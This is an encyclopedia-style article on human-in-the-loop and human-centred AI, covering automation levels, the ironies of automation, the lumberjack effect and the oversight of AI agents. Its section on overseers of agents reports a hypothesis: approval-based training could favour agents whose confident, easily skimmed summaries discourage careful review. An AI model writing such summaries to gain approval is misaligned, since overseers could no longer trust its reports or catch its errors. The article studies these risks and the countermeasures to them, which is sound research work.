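# Human-in-the-loop and human-centred artificial intelligence

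## What "human in the loop" and "human-centred AI" mean

An artificial intelligence (AI) system is human-in-the-loop if it cannot learn, or cannot act, without a person's input at a set point. A radiologist who must confirm a computer's reading of a scan before it enters the patient's file is in the loop, and so is the worker who labelled the scans the computer learned from. Human-centred AI is a wider programme whose supporters want developers to design and judge AI by what it does for the people who use it or live with its effects. They also want people to stay in control of it.

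The idea of a human in the loop is the older of the two. Engineers were writing about a "man in the loop" in the middle of the twentieth century. The term "human-centred AI" appears in research from 1999, according to *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023). But most of the definitions that researchers now cite date from 2019 and 2020, when Stanford University opened an institute for human-centred AI and the American computer scientist Ben Shneiderman began to publish on the subject.

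### People in the loop

In control engineering, the loop is a feedback loop. A pilot reads an instrument, moves the stick, sees the instrument change as the aircraft responds, and corrects again. From the 1950s to the 1970s, researchers studied pilots, drivers and gunners as one element in such a loop and tried to describe their responses with the same mathematics they used for the rest of the machine. Simulator builders adopted the phrase "human in the loop" for simulations in which a real person operates imitation equipment. The phrase also entered arguments about whether an autonomous weapon may fire before an operator has approved the target.

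The debate over autonomous weapons popularized three terms that people now apply to AI in general. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. With the human out of the loop, nobody is involved in the individual action. The first two differ in practice when the person does nothing. If a bank uses a model to decide on loans and a clerk must approve every decision, no loans go out while the clerk is at lunch. If the clerk only monitors the system and can halt it, loans continue to go out.

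Machine-learning researchers also use "human in the loop" in a different sense, to describe people helping to develop a model. People often supply the examples a model learns from by labelling pictures, correcting the model's output, or choosing which of two answers they prefer. Maadi, Khorshidi and Aickelin (2021), in *A Review on Human–AI Interaction in Machine Learning*, find that people take part at every stage, from producing and cleaning the data to building, evaluating and refining the model. They reserve the term "interactive machine learning" for cases in which a person steers the training and refinement. In one project they review, researchers trained neural networks to find demographic details in doctors' notes. People relabelled some of the training notes by hand, then the researchers retrained the networks and repeated the cycle.

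People who help train an AI system have usually finished their work before anyone relies on it. Thousands of paid raters may have helped train a chatbot to be polite, for example, but it may still answer every user with nobody checking. So a company that advertises "humans in the loop" may mean that people approve what its system does, or only that people helped to train it. *What is Human-in-the-Loop?*, a glossary entry from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, covers both meanings, with people who "may provide guidance, correct errors, or make final decisions".

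When the phrase "human in the loop" moved from cockpits to offices, it lost the engineer's sense of a loop, in which people see the results of their actions. A pilot sees within moments whether a correction has worked. A clerk who approves loans may never learn which borrowers repaid, so the clerk works at a checkpoint and is hardly in a loop in that sense.

### Human factors and human-computer interaction

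Much of what researchers know about such checkpoints comes from human factors, the field that studies how people perform as parts of technical systems such as cockpits and control rooms. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (Xu, 2026) describes how operators had to adapt to machines through training and skill until the Second World War, after which designers began to adapt machines to operators. The war brought many psychologists into this work. At Tufts College in Massachusetts, for example, a study of anti-aircraft artillery that began in 1942 led to a target-tracking simulator. Human factors researchers still study how long people can watch a display before they miss a signal, and how their performance changes as the level of automation rises, meaning how much of a task, and which stages of it, the machine carries out.

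Human-computer interaction, or HCI, is the field that studies and designs how people use computers. It grew with the personal computer in the 1980s, when manufacturers were still designing mainly for experts. Shneiderman, who helped build the field, describes its methods in *Human-Centered AI*, an essay in Issues in Science and Technology: controlled laboratory experiments, usability studies, observation of people at their ordinary work, and case studies that last for weeks. One of its lasting products is the screen where a user can drag a file into a bin and see it disappear. AI makes this kind of design harder. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (Xu, 2025) contrasts washing machines and lifts, which follow fixed rules, with AI systems, whose output can vary and can surprise even their makers. Because the output can vary, a designer can no longer check each screen once and know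 what every user will see.

### Definitions of human-centred AI

Researchers use Shneiderman's definition of human-centred AI more often than any other. In the version Schmager and colleagues quote, human-centred AI is about "amplifying, augmenting, and enhancing human performance" with systems that are reliable, safe and trustworthy. These systems should also support people's belief in their own abilities, encourage creativity, clarify who is responsible, and help people take part in social life. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, Shneiderman (2020) adds that a system can have high automation and high human control at once, and urges designers to empower people instead of emulating them.

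Shneiderman's essay gives the example of an older person who struggles to clear the table. A conventional AI project might build a robot to carry the plates to the kitchen. Shneiderman would put a small dishwasher in or beside the table, so that the person can slide the plates in unaided. His design uses no AI. It follows from a definition of human-centred AI that starts from what people can do, which makes human-centred AI partly a view about when to leave AI out.

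Wei Xu, a human factors researcher, defines human-centred AI in three parts: technology, human factors and ethics. Technology covers what developers can build and how robustly it performs. Human factors covers whether people can understand, use and control the result, and ethics covers fairness, privacy and accountability. Xu argues that all three are necessary because developers who attend to technology but neglect ethics risk doing harm. If they neglect human factors, people will not take up the product, and if they neglect technology, their well-meant product will not scale.

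Stanford HAI bases its definition of human-centred AI on its initials. At its launch in 2019, it committed to studying AI's human impact, to applications that augment people rather than replace them, and to developing intelligence "as subtle and nuanced as human intelligence". James Landay, now its director, wants designers to consider three levels: the user, the community and society. In Stanford HAI's *How Do We Design and Develop Human-Centered AI?* (2022), he applies them to self-driving cars. The person in the driving seat needs a readable console, cyclists and pedestrians need a car that works with them, and for society, designers have to consider whether easier commuting will fill a city's roads. Landay cites a Texas study whose researchers predicted worse congestion.

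The three versions agree that AI should extend what people can do but disagree about whether it should resemble people. Shneiderman treats imitation of human abilities as a poor guide to useful products, though Shneiderman (2022), an overview also titled *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, accepts it as a valid aim for science. Xu originally called for technology "more like human intelligence" in a 2019 definition quoted by Schmager and colleagues, and Stanford's founders wanted much the same. Both have since softened this aim. Xu's later account of the technology part covers robustness, security and explanation, and Stanford HAI's *About* page now says AI should be "inspired by human intelligence". The disagreement has practical consequences. For example, a developer of a humanoid care robot could have claimed support from Stanford's founding principles but not from Shneiderman.

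Regulators also use the term in another sense. In 2019, the European Commission's expert group on AI defined a human-centric approach by the moral status of human beings and service to the common good, in language closer to that of rights than of design.

The research literature is as varied as the definitions. Capel and Brereton (2023) reviewed and mapped papers that explicitly use "human-centered artificial intelligence", "human-centered machine learning" or a variant. According to Xu's summary, the review covers more than 250 papers, which fall into four themes: AI that explains its outputs, human-centred design and evaluation, teams of people and AI, and ethical AI. Capel and Brereton describe ethical AI and interaction with AI as the emerging areas. One axis of their map runs from work that starts from human values to work that starts from AI, and the other runs from AI at the design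 stage to AI in use. The map includes both mathematical models of human behaviour and workshops in which future users help to design a product. Because the reviewers searched for the label, the map can omit human-centred work that doesn't use it and include work that is human-centred only in name.

About two-thirds of the 109 papers that Schmager and colleagues examined gave no definition of human-centred AI. *What is Human-Centeredness in Human-Centered AI?*, a 2025 study, gathered 81 definitions, extracted 78 attributes and reduced these to 26. The reduced list still has "human-centric design" and "human-centered design principles" as separate items. Because the term has so many meanings, a finding about one kind of human-centred AI carries over poorly to another. For example, an experiment on explanations is not evidence for or against having nurses help design a hospital system.

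The cognitive scientist Guest (2025) objects to the term more fundamentally. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* argues that all AI already has people at its centre, because it takes over some human mental work and usually depends on more of it, out of the user's sight. On this view, the useful question is how a given tool affects a given person's skill. A calculator gets in the way of learning for a child who has not learned to add, while an adult who can add loses nothing by using one. This is a good objection to treating "human-centred" as a property of a product alone. It leaves room for the narrower meaning that most of the definitions share, which is to design and judge AI by what it does for the people who use it or are affected by it, while keeping people in control. Schmager and colleagues sum this up as augmentation and control.

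### A person in the loop of a badly designed system

A clerk who must sign 300 AI decisions in an eight-hour day has 96 seconds for each, even without a break. No decision takes effect without the signature, so the clerk is in the loop in the strictest sense. But the job is not human-centred, because it wasn't designed around what a person needs or can do. The clerk has too little time to read a file of any length, has no say in the pace, and becomes answerable by signing for whatever goes wrong.

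Translators describe something similar. Many now work with machine translation and remain responsible for the final text. *Toward human-centered AI-assisted terminology work* (San Martín, 2025) reviews research showing that agencies and clients often impose the tools, mainly to raise speed and cut costs, and break the work into small fragments. In one survey, 50 translators working in the United States expected to lose control over how AI enters their work, and they attributed this to decisions from above rather than to AI itself. The sample is small and the answers concern expectations, but they point to a problem with who decides how AI is used, which having a human in the loop does not resolve.

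A lift, by contrast, is designed around people but has no human in the loop. Passengers press a button, the doors reopen if someone is in the way, and an alarm is within reach, but nobody approves the lift's movements. Shneiderman calls such machines "active appliances", which run by themselves within limits that everyone understands. A lift is not AI, however, and people accept it without an approval step because it is predictable enough for its makers to test nearly everything it will do. Designers have much weaker grounds for leaving the person out when they cannot foresee a system's behaviour.

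Some advocates of human-centred AI have turned against the older phrase "human in the loop". According to Stanford HAI's *AI in the Loop* (2022), practitioners who use it picture a model that runs largely by itself, with occasional human input. The institute's faculty prefer to put the AI in the loop and leave the person in charge, as when AI assists a doctor. Shneiderman thinks the phrase suggests a "grudging acceptance" of control panels by engineers who would rather do without them. He proposes "Humans in the group; computers in the loop" instead.

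The people a system affects may also have no part in operating it. Jodi Forlizzi of Carnegie Mellon University, who worked with a labour union to study automation in hotels and casinos, told a Stanford conference in 2022 about a casino that had replaced its bartenders with an automated system. The cocktail servers complained that the drinks were poor and slow to arrive, and that their tips had fallen. Having a supervisor approve every drink would have put a human in the loop without helping the servers.

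### Model scores and human reliance

Advocates of human-centred AI contrast it with purely technical progress, meaning work that raises a model's score when researchers test the model alone. For example, developers count it as an advance when a translation program gains two points of accuracy on a standard set of sentences. Saleema Amershi of Microsoft Research told the same Stanford conference that developers mostly ask what models can do, when they should ask what people can do with them. *Human Centred AI*, Margot Brereton's research programme at Queensland University of Technology, similarly criticises a "technical push" in AI design that gave less thought to human capabilities and needs.

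Amershi's example was a Palestinian man who posted "Good morning" in Arabic on Facebook. The site's software translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and police arrested and questioned him before the company apologised. In an accuracy score, this mistranslation counts the same as any other wrong sentence. It was dangerous because of its meaning and because people acted on the Hebrew without checking the Arabic. A more accurate program would leave fewer such sentences for anyone to catch, but a score measured on the model alone does not show what people will do with the errors that remain.

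Researchers call accepting a machine's wrong advice overreliance, and rejecting its correct advice underreliance. A driver who follows a satnav into a street closed for roadworks is overrelying on it. A driver who distrusts its suggested detour around a real traffic jam, and spends half an hour in the queue, is underrelying on it. Automation bias is a narrower term than overreliance and means following a machine's advice when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. The driver in the closed street shows automation bias if they passed a large "road closed" sign and carried on because the satnav's route went that way, but not if there was no sign to see.

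The remedy depends on whether there was a sign. If there was none, only a better map or a second source of information would have helped. If the sign was in plain view, the problem was the driver's attention or trust. It is also easy to fix overreliance by causing underreliance, or the reverse, since a driver who never obeys the satnav cannot overrely on it and one who always obeys cannot underrely on it. If the satnav is right 98 times in 100, a driver who always obeys it will have two bad trips in 100, and one who overrules it on hunches may well do worse. Judging whether people use AI advice well therefore requires counting both kinds of mistake and knowing how often the advice was right.

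### Three claims and the evidence for them

Supporters of human-in-the-loop and human-centred AI make three claims that evidence can check:

- People who work with AI do better.
- People catch the errors that AI makes.
- A human-centred focus changes how developers design AI systems and how organisations oversee them.

A claim that people and AI do "better" together needs a baseline. Augmentation means that a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy, which some researchers call complementarity, means that the person with AI does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Suppose a doctor reaches the right diagnosis in 80 cases out of 100, the doctor with AI in 85, and the AI alone in 90. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI is more accurate without the doctor, and the hospital would have to consider what the doctor adds.

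The claim about errors concerns overseers, the people whose job is to check an AI system's outputs or actions and to correct or stop them. This claim can be false even when augmentation succeeds, because an overseer may do better on average with the machine's help and still miss a rare error that kills a patient.

A company can adopt the vocabulary of human-centred AI without changing what it builds. Bingley, Curtis and colleagues (2023) start from this doubt in *Where is the human in human-centered AI?*, where they consider it unclear whether existing principles and practices do enough to shift attention from technology to people.

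No single kind of evidence can settle all of this. Theory can establish when a person and a model could outperform either alone, but not how often those conditions hold. Machine-learning experiments measure how people's labels and corrections affect a model, mostly by its score. In controlled experiments with people, researchers know the right answers and can assign AI help at random, which isolates its effect, but the tasks are often short and low-stakes. Field trials and observation offer less control but cover real workloads, and if they run long enough they can also detect deskilling, the loss of a person's own skill because a machine now does the task. Accident investigators reconstruct in detail how oversight failed, but they don't investigate the faults that operators caught, so their reports cannot yield a failure rate. Surveys and interviews with designers record what designers say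 they do. A law can require human oversight, but it takes a separate study of the people who carry it out to find out whether they catch more errors because of the law.

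## Human factors theory of people who supervise machines

Human-centred AI takes most of its ideas about overseers from human factors research on pilots, air traffic controllers and control-room operators. Xu's list of AI's limitations includes several problems these workers have with automation, such as lost manual skills and confusion about what the machine is doing. The theory behind these problems is more than forty years old and holds that people who supervise a reliable machine gradually miss more of its mistakes, and that making the machine more reliable can make this worse.

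### Levels and stages of automation

In 1978, Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a report on the control of undersea robots. It contained a scale of ten levels for how a person and a computer can share a decision. Later researchers usually give it in roughly this form:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing: the person decides and acts |
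| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts without reference to the person |

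On this scale, an overseer is in the loop up to level 5, on the loop at level 6, and entirely out of the loop at level 10.

The scale treats a task as one decision, so its single number from one to ten is a poor description of a task whose parts are automated to different levels. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different level. In a water-treatment works that adds chlorine to drinking water, for example, sensors measure the water, a program forecasts how much chlorine it will need, an operator or a program chooses the dose, and a pump delivers it. The works could automate the forecast and leave the choice of dose to an operator, or it could automate both.

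Researchers often combine levels and stages into a "degree of automation", which rises when a machine does more of one stage or takes on a later one. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that the choice of degree matters because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

### The ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of that change. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing about chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. She describes a designer who considers operators unreliable and tries to replace them with automation. But designers make mistakes too, and operators have to deal with the results. Designers can also automate only what they know how to specify, so operators are left with the rest. At the waterworks, the software would handle routine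 operation, leaving the operator to deal with emergencies such as a burst main or a contaminated reservoir.

Automation leaves the hard cases to human operators. When an operator has to take over, something has usually gone wrong with the process, so the operator needs more skill and fewer distractions than usual. But the software now does the routine work on which operators used to practise.

The operator must also check the software, which Bainbridge called a "more serious irony". The works installed the software because it weighs more readings, more quickly, than a person can, so the operator can't verify each dose as it happens and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. It is odd to make human judgement the final check if the works automated the decision because it did not trust that judgement.

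The most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because they fail so rarely that operators get little practice at handling failures.

### One operator and a reliable machine

Suppose the waterworks' software chooses a chlorine dose every five minutes and is wrong once in 1,000 decisions. It makes 96 decisions in an eight-hour shift, so its operator can expect about one error every ten shifts. She controlled the chlorine by hand for years before the waterworks installed the software.

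An operator's vigilance, or ability to keep watching for a rare signal, declines first. Bainbridge cites Norman Mackworth's experiments, published in 1950, as evidence that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it, and the operator's shift lasts eight hours. An alarm would help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Her employer could require her to write down the readings every hour, but people can copy numbers without taking them in.

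People who supervise reliable software become complacent over weeks. They could still check it properly, but they do so less often because it has been right every time they looked. This is partly sensible, because checks take time that they could spend on other work. The danger is that they base their rate of checking on ordinary weeks and get no warning when an unusual one begins. The safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had been looking at a phone.

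A person who supervises a machine also loses situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening now, what it means and what will probably happen next. In Bainbridge's day, operators who ran a process by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. A person who only monitors the process can read the current chlorine level without having that feel. People are also poor judges of their own awareness. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 37 studies that found very little correlation between people's actual and perceived awareness. It also cites a survey of Tesla drivers in which 46% believed that the car's autopilot improved their situation awareness and 45% reported greater complacency. *Research shows vehicle automation can leave drivers at risk* (Downes, 2025) describes a study at Macquarie University in Australia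 in which drivers using automation overestimated their awareness and recognised hazards more slowly than those driving by hand. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found a moderate association between situation awareness and performance, so awareness is only part of performing well.

One night the waterworks' chlorine pump begins to leak. The software compensates by running the pump faster, so the chlorine reading stays normal for hours. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault in this way until nobody can correct it. When the pump reaches its top speed, the chlorine level drops and the alarm sounds. The operator now has to work out whether the pump, the sensor or the incoming water is to blame. She starts with so little information that the return to manual control is slow. She raises the dose, sees no change, raises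 it again and overshoots. Studies of process operators found that beginners also made a plant swing around its target, while experienced operators moved it to a new setting smoothly and in few steps.

An experienced operator who supervises an automated plant can come to behave like a beginner because of deskilling, the loss of skill through disuse. Physical skills deteriorate, especially the fine judgement of when and how far to adjust a control. Knowledge also fades, since people recall best what they use often. Researchers have measured a decline in skill among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI. The operator's successor may be even less skilled, having never run the plant by hand. Bainbridge was concerned that the automated plants of 1983 relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have.

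The remedies in *Ironies of Automation* follow from these mechanisms. Operators should control the process by hand briefly in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. At one plant that Bainbridge knew of, managers had to be present at night because the operators would otherwise switch to manual control, which at least kept them in practice. Training should cover general strategies, because nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault. Automatic systems should fail obviously, and they should shut the process down by themselves where a shutdown is simple and cheap.

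### The lumberjack effect

In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey tested part of this theory in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation, on tasks such as air traffic control and process control. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated rank correlations. A correlation of +1 would mean that results always improved with more automation, and −1 that they always got worse.

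While the automation worked, people performed better with more of it (an average correlation of +0.51 across 16 experiments). After it failed and they had to do the task themselves, they performed worse the more automation they had been using (−0.34 across nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to be lower with more automation (−0.29). Workload fell a little on average, although two of the 12 experiments that measured it found a strong correlation in the opposite direction. Wickens called the trade-off between routine performance and recovery the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The correlations give its direction but not its size, so designers cannot use them to decide how much routine improvement would justify a slower recovery.

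Performance after a failure worsened most sharply where the machine went from analysing information to choosing an action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. At the waterworks, this would be a reason to automate the forecast but let the operator choose the dose, since choosing it makes her think about the state of the plant. A sharper decline at this boundary is plausible, but the −0.90 is weak evidence for it because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a failure, and members of Onnasch's team had run both.

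Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear control rooms, doubt that the trade-off applies to skilled professionals. They pointed out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that 14 of the 18 experiments had used students. The other four showed no consistent pattern, and only one, with air traffic controllers, had measured performance after a failure. It found no effect of the degree of automation. Practitioners also had doubts about the scales. Several airlines wrote policies around fixed levels of automation, then revised them because pilots combine the autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that do not fit ordered levels. At a 2014 workshop on automated drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

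Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested licensed crews in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. The crews followed realistic procedures with different degrees of automation. With more automation, their situation awareness rose and they handled failures no worse.

Members of the meta-analysis team, including Wickens and Onnasch, disputed the test in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They noted that a valve in the plant had failed, while the software that helped the crews kept working. More help from working software could well make a broken valve easier to manage. On the awareness questionnaire, crews had to say which readings were important, not what their values were. With only eight crews, the experiment could also have missed a real effect, and the crews' own ratings of how far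 out of the loop automation had left them did fit the lumberjack pattern. The point about the valve is hard to answer, because the theory concerns what people do when the automation itself fails. But Wickens and colleagues also conceded that their meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings, and they called the question open.

A more recent experiment supports the trade-off, though again with students. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, had 204 of them direct simulated air traffic. Half used software that highlighted aircraft on converging paths at the same height, and half used software that moved the aircraft apart automatically. Both versions missed the same six of 30 conflicts, and students with the more automated version took longer to step in. Across both groups, students resolved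 fewer of the missed conflicts when they were more tired or had a heavier workload than usual. They resolved more when they trusted the software more than usual, the opposite of what a simple account of complacency would predict. The software's error rate was also much higher than the waterworks', so we can learn little from the experiment about how months of near-perfect service affect an overseer.

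### Five ironies of AI

Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, did much to develop the idea of situation awareness. In 2017 she summed up three decades of research as an "automation conundrum": the more automated and reliable a system is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over in time. Endsley argues that AI has all of the older problems and five new ones.

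The first irony is that AI is still not very intelligent, so people have to stay involved. This claim is much less convincing now, because it rests partly on a description of early-2023 ChatGPT as an excellent mimic that could only rephrase its data, and current models can solve many problems that are new to them. The other four ironies don't depend on AI being weak.

People find AI harder to understand as it becomes more capable and adaptive. A system that has learned from examples has no list of rules for an operator to study, and an update can make users' knowledge of it out of date. People usually cope with an unreliable tool by paying closer attention when they feel unsure. This works less well with more capable AI because, as the Tesla drivers' answers suggest, people may feel well informed when they are not.

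The fourth irony is that employers often expect users to correct for an AI system's biases, although users know less about those biases than its developers do. Even the developers may not know what biases the system has picked up from its training data. Users also tend to see the AI's recommendation before they have formed a view and then look for evidence that supports it, so their judgement is not an independent check on the AI.

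The more naturally an AI system communicates, the harder it is to tell how much to trust it. A display can show that a reading is old or comes from a faulty sensor, while a chatbot may present good and bad information in the same confident prose. In a test that Endsley cites, ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 topics known for misinformation. That figure dates from January 2023 and doesn't show how current models perform, but fluent prose still leaves out many of the cues that people use to judge information.

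Endsley proposes that developers label AI output, explain how their systems work, and build displays that show what a system has perceived, what it will do next and how confident it is. She favours such displays over explanations when people have to act quickly, because they have no time to read. She also recommends testing the person and the AI together, and again when the AI changes. In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, she is less concerned about low-risk uses such as film recommendations, where people can tolerate a bad result.

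### Overseers of AI agents

AI agents are systems, usually built on language models, that carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. A coding agent, for example, may read a program, plan a change, edit the files and run the tests. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply the ironies of automation to the people who supervise agents. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the way companies now build and deploy agents speeds this up.

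The person overseeing an agent is usually also its user, who wants the task finished. The agent produces plans and actions faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly asks for permission. After enough requests, people approve without looking closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As people hand over more of the work, they get less practice in the skills they need to judge it.

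Training on human feedback adds a risk that had no counterpart in Bainbridge's control rooms. Developers often train language models this way, and may count a user's approval as a sign of success. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour agents that write confident, easily skimmed summaries. Such summaries make careful review less likely, so the next round of approvals is an even less reliable guide for training. This loop can form without anyone intending it. Mitchell and colleagues present it as a possibility, and support it mainly with studies of chatbots, whose users preferred and trusted models that agreed with them. Their evidence for lasting damage to overseers is also indirect. It includes developers' accounts of their own boredom and a study that found lower brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Neither measures whether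 people catch fewer errors after a year of supervising agents.

Some of their proposals are for developers and others are for the organisations that use agents. A developer could make the overseer record a decision before seeing the agent's, or require explicit verification before the agent takes a consequential step such as deleting a database. Agents could present related changes together instead of asking about each one, and software could check whatever needs no judgement. Employers would schedule breaks, rotate overseers between tasks and have them regularly work without AI. They would also drop output targets that reward quick approval, and stop people from overseeing work they would benefit from approving.

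Employers could also plant known errors in an agent's output and see whether the overseer catches them. They could then give overseers who miss the errors a break or retraining. Bainbridge thought it a mistake to increase a computer's failure rate artificially, because operators would stop trusting it. Employers might avoid this by telling overseers about the planted errors, but overseers who expect a test may be more alert than usual. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Many of their measures also take up time that the employer bought the agent to save.

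Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. They argue that better explanations and logs won't solve the problem either, because tired people don't read explanations closely and no interface can make up for an exhausting schedule. They also reply to those who expect better-aligned AI to make oversight unnecessary, arguing that this relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated and that laws and safety frameworks already require oversight. This last reply is reasonable for now, but it doesn't settle what a person should do once an agent is right more often than its overseer, a question that *Ironies of Automation* didn't answer well either.

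### From cockpits to language-model agents

Of these mechanisms, deskilling probably carries over best to agents, because it requires only that people stop doing the work. It may even be worse with agents, since airlines and nuclear plants train and license their operators and test them in simulators, while anyone can start supervising a coding agent without having learned to program.

The research on vigilance applies less well to people who oversee AI agents. Mackworth's half-hour limit is for displays on which very little happens, whereas an agent's overseer faces a lot of text and requests. A waterworks operator and an agent's overseer may both miss an important error, but a remedy that helps one could harm the other, because the operator needs something to do and the overseer needs fewer interruptions.

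The harm from a slow return to control depends on whether the work can wait. A pilot has to keep flying while working out what has failed, but a developer can usually stop a coding agent, read for an hour and restore yesterday's files. Losing situation awareness then delays the developer but does little damage. The developer's position is closer to the pilot's when an agent can send money, publish private data or delete the only copy of a file.

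Errors can also be harder to spot in an AI agent's work. The waterworks operator can compare a chlorine reading with its target value, but there is often no such value for a report or a piece of code, and a wrong answer can be as well written as a right one. Bainbridge argued that if people are to monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must make them by methods and at a speed people can follow, even when this is less efficient, a condition few agents would meet.

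An agent that plans a code change and makes it goes beyond analysing information to choosing and carrying out an action. Onnasch and her colleagues found that this is the step at which people's performance suffers most when automation fails. A developer could instead use the same model to investigate a fault and suggest causes, then choose the repair themselves. If the lumberjack effect holds for agents, developers who work this way should be slower at routine work but better at recovering when the model is wrong. A trial could test this by assigning professional developers to one arrangement or the other for several months and planting the same errors in both.

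## The argument that high automation and high human control can go together

In his 2020 account of human-centred AI, Shneiderman argues that automation and human control can rise together, and that designers should usually try to raise both. He calls Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale of automation "mind-limiting". A developer who lets a model diagnose a fault but chooses the repair herself gives up some automation to keep some control. The scale makes this trade-off look unavoidable, because each step towards full automation leaves the person with less to decide.

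### The four quadrants

Shneiderman replaces the scale with a chart that has one axis for human control and another for automation. He places familiar devices in each quadrant:

| | Low automation | High automation |
|---|---|---|
| High human control | Piano, bicycle | Phone camera, lift |
| Low human control | Clock, mousetrap, land mine | Airbag, pacemaker |

A phone camera sets the focus and exposure and compensates for shaking hands, while its user frames the picture and can tap the screen to focus elsewhere. Shneiderman recommends this combination of high automation and high human control for complex, poorly understood tasks in varying conditions. He accepts low human control where a task is predictable, like changing gear on an ordinary road, or where there is "no time for human intervention or control", as in a crash. He also accepts low automation where people want to master a skill,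 such as playing the piano.

Designers can give a system too much automation or too much human control. Boeing's designers were so confident in one of the 737 MAX's automatic flight controls that the manual did not mention it and pilots were not trained to override it. Too much human control lets people make fatal mistakes, so an interlock stops pilots from engaging reverse thrust until a landing-gear sensor shows that the aircraft is on the ground.

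Shneiderman uses hospital pain relief to show that one product could fall in any quadrant. A morphine drip that delivers a fixed dose has low automation and low human control. A machine that chooses the dose from sensor readings adds automation, but its sensors can't measure how much pain the patient feels. A trigger lets the patient ask for more, with a lockout of six to ten minutes to prevent an overdose. In Shneiderman's preferred design, the patient keeps the trigger, the machine calculates a dose suited to the patient, and staff in a control centre monitor hundreds of pumps.

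### The argument and its premises

The case for aiming at the camera's quadrant has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Automation and human control are separate dimensions.
2. Good design can achieve a high level of both.
3. Systems with a high level of both are more reliable, safe and trustworthy.
4. Designers should therefore aim for a high level of both.

Automation and human control are separate dimensions if "automation" means how much of the work a machine does. Someone with a thermostat, for example, does none of the work of heating the house but has more control over the temperature than someone who feeds a stove. But if "automation" means how much the machine decides without asking anyone, then more automation is less human control by definition. The ten-level scale mostly measures automation in the second sense.

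Researchers who write about AI agents have kept a single scale for the second sense, but they separate it from an agent's capability and from what its tools allow it to do. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat an agent's autonomy as a design decision separate from its capability. The user still does less at each successive level of their five-level scale, moving from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly separates how far an agent works without its user from how much its tools allow it to do. An agent with many tools that keeps asking for feedback has high agency and low autonomy. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), human control becomes less direct, and mistakes harder to reverse, as the permitted level of autonomy rises. This work supports a modest form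 of the first premise, that a powerful machine can still be supervised.

The second premise holds for the camera, whose user sees the picture before taking it and can take another. It fails for the airbag, which has to inflate within a few hundredths of a second, too fast for a driver to intervene through any interface. People can control an airbag only in advance, as when a parent switches off the one in front of a child seat. A pacemaker patient can't approve each pulse either, but a cardiologist chooses the settings and can change them at a check-up. Shneiderman's placement of the pacemaker is right for a single heartbeat, but it less clearly applies to ten years of treatment. The chart also doesn't specify whether the patient or the doctor should have control.

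A coding agent is a harder test, because it may take hundreds of steps towards a goal its user described in a sentence. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change. Each prompt led to around ten actions on average, and sometimes more than 100. Experts' prompts led to about 12 actions and novices' to about five, and experts' sessions were more than twice as likely to end in verified success. This fits the second premise, since the people best able to direct the agent also got more work out of it.

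The same data show a trade-off between user control and automation. The agent took about eight actions per prompt when users made more than 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when the agent made more than 80% of the planning decisions. An AI model sorted the decisions by reading transcripts, and the percentages don't account for how much each decision mattered.

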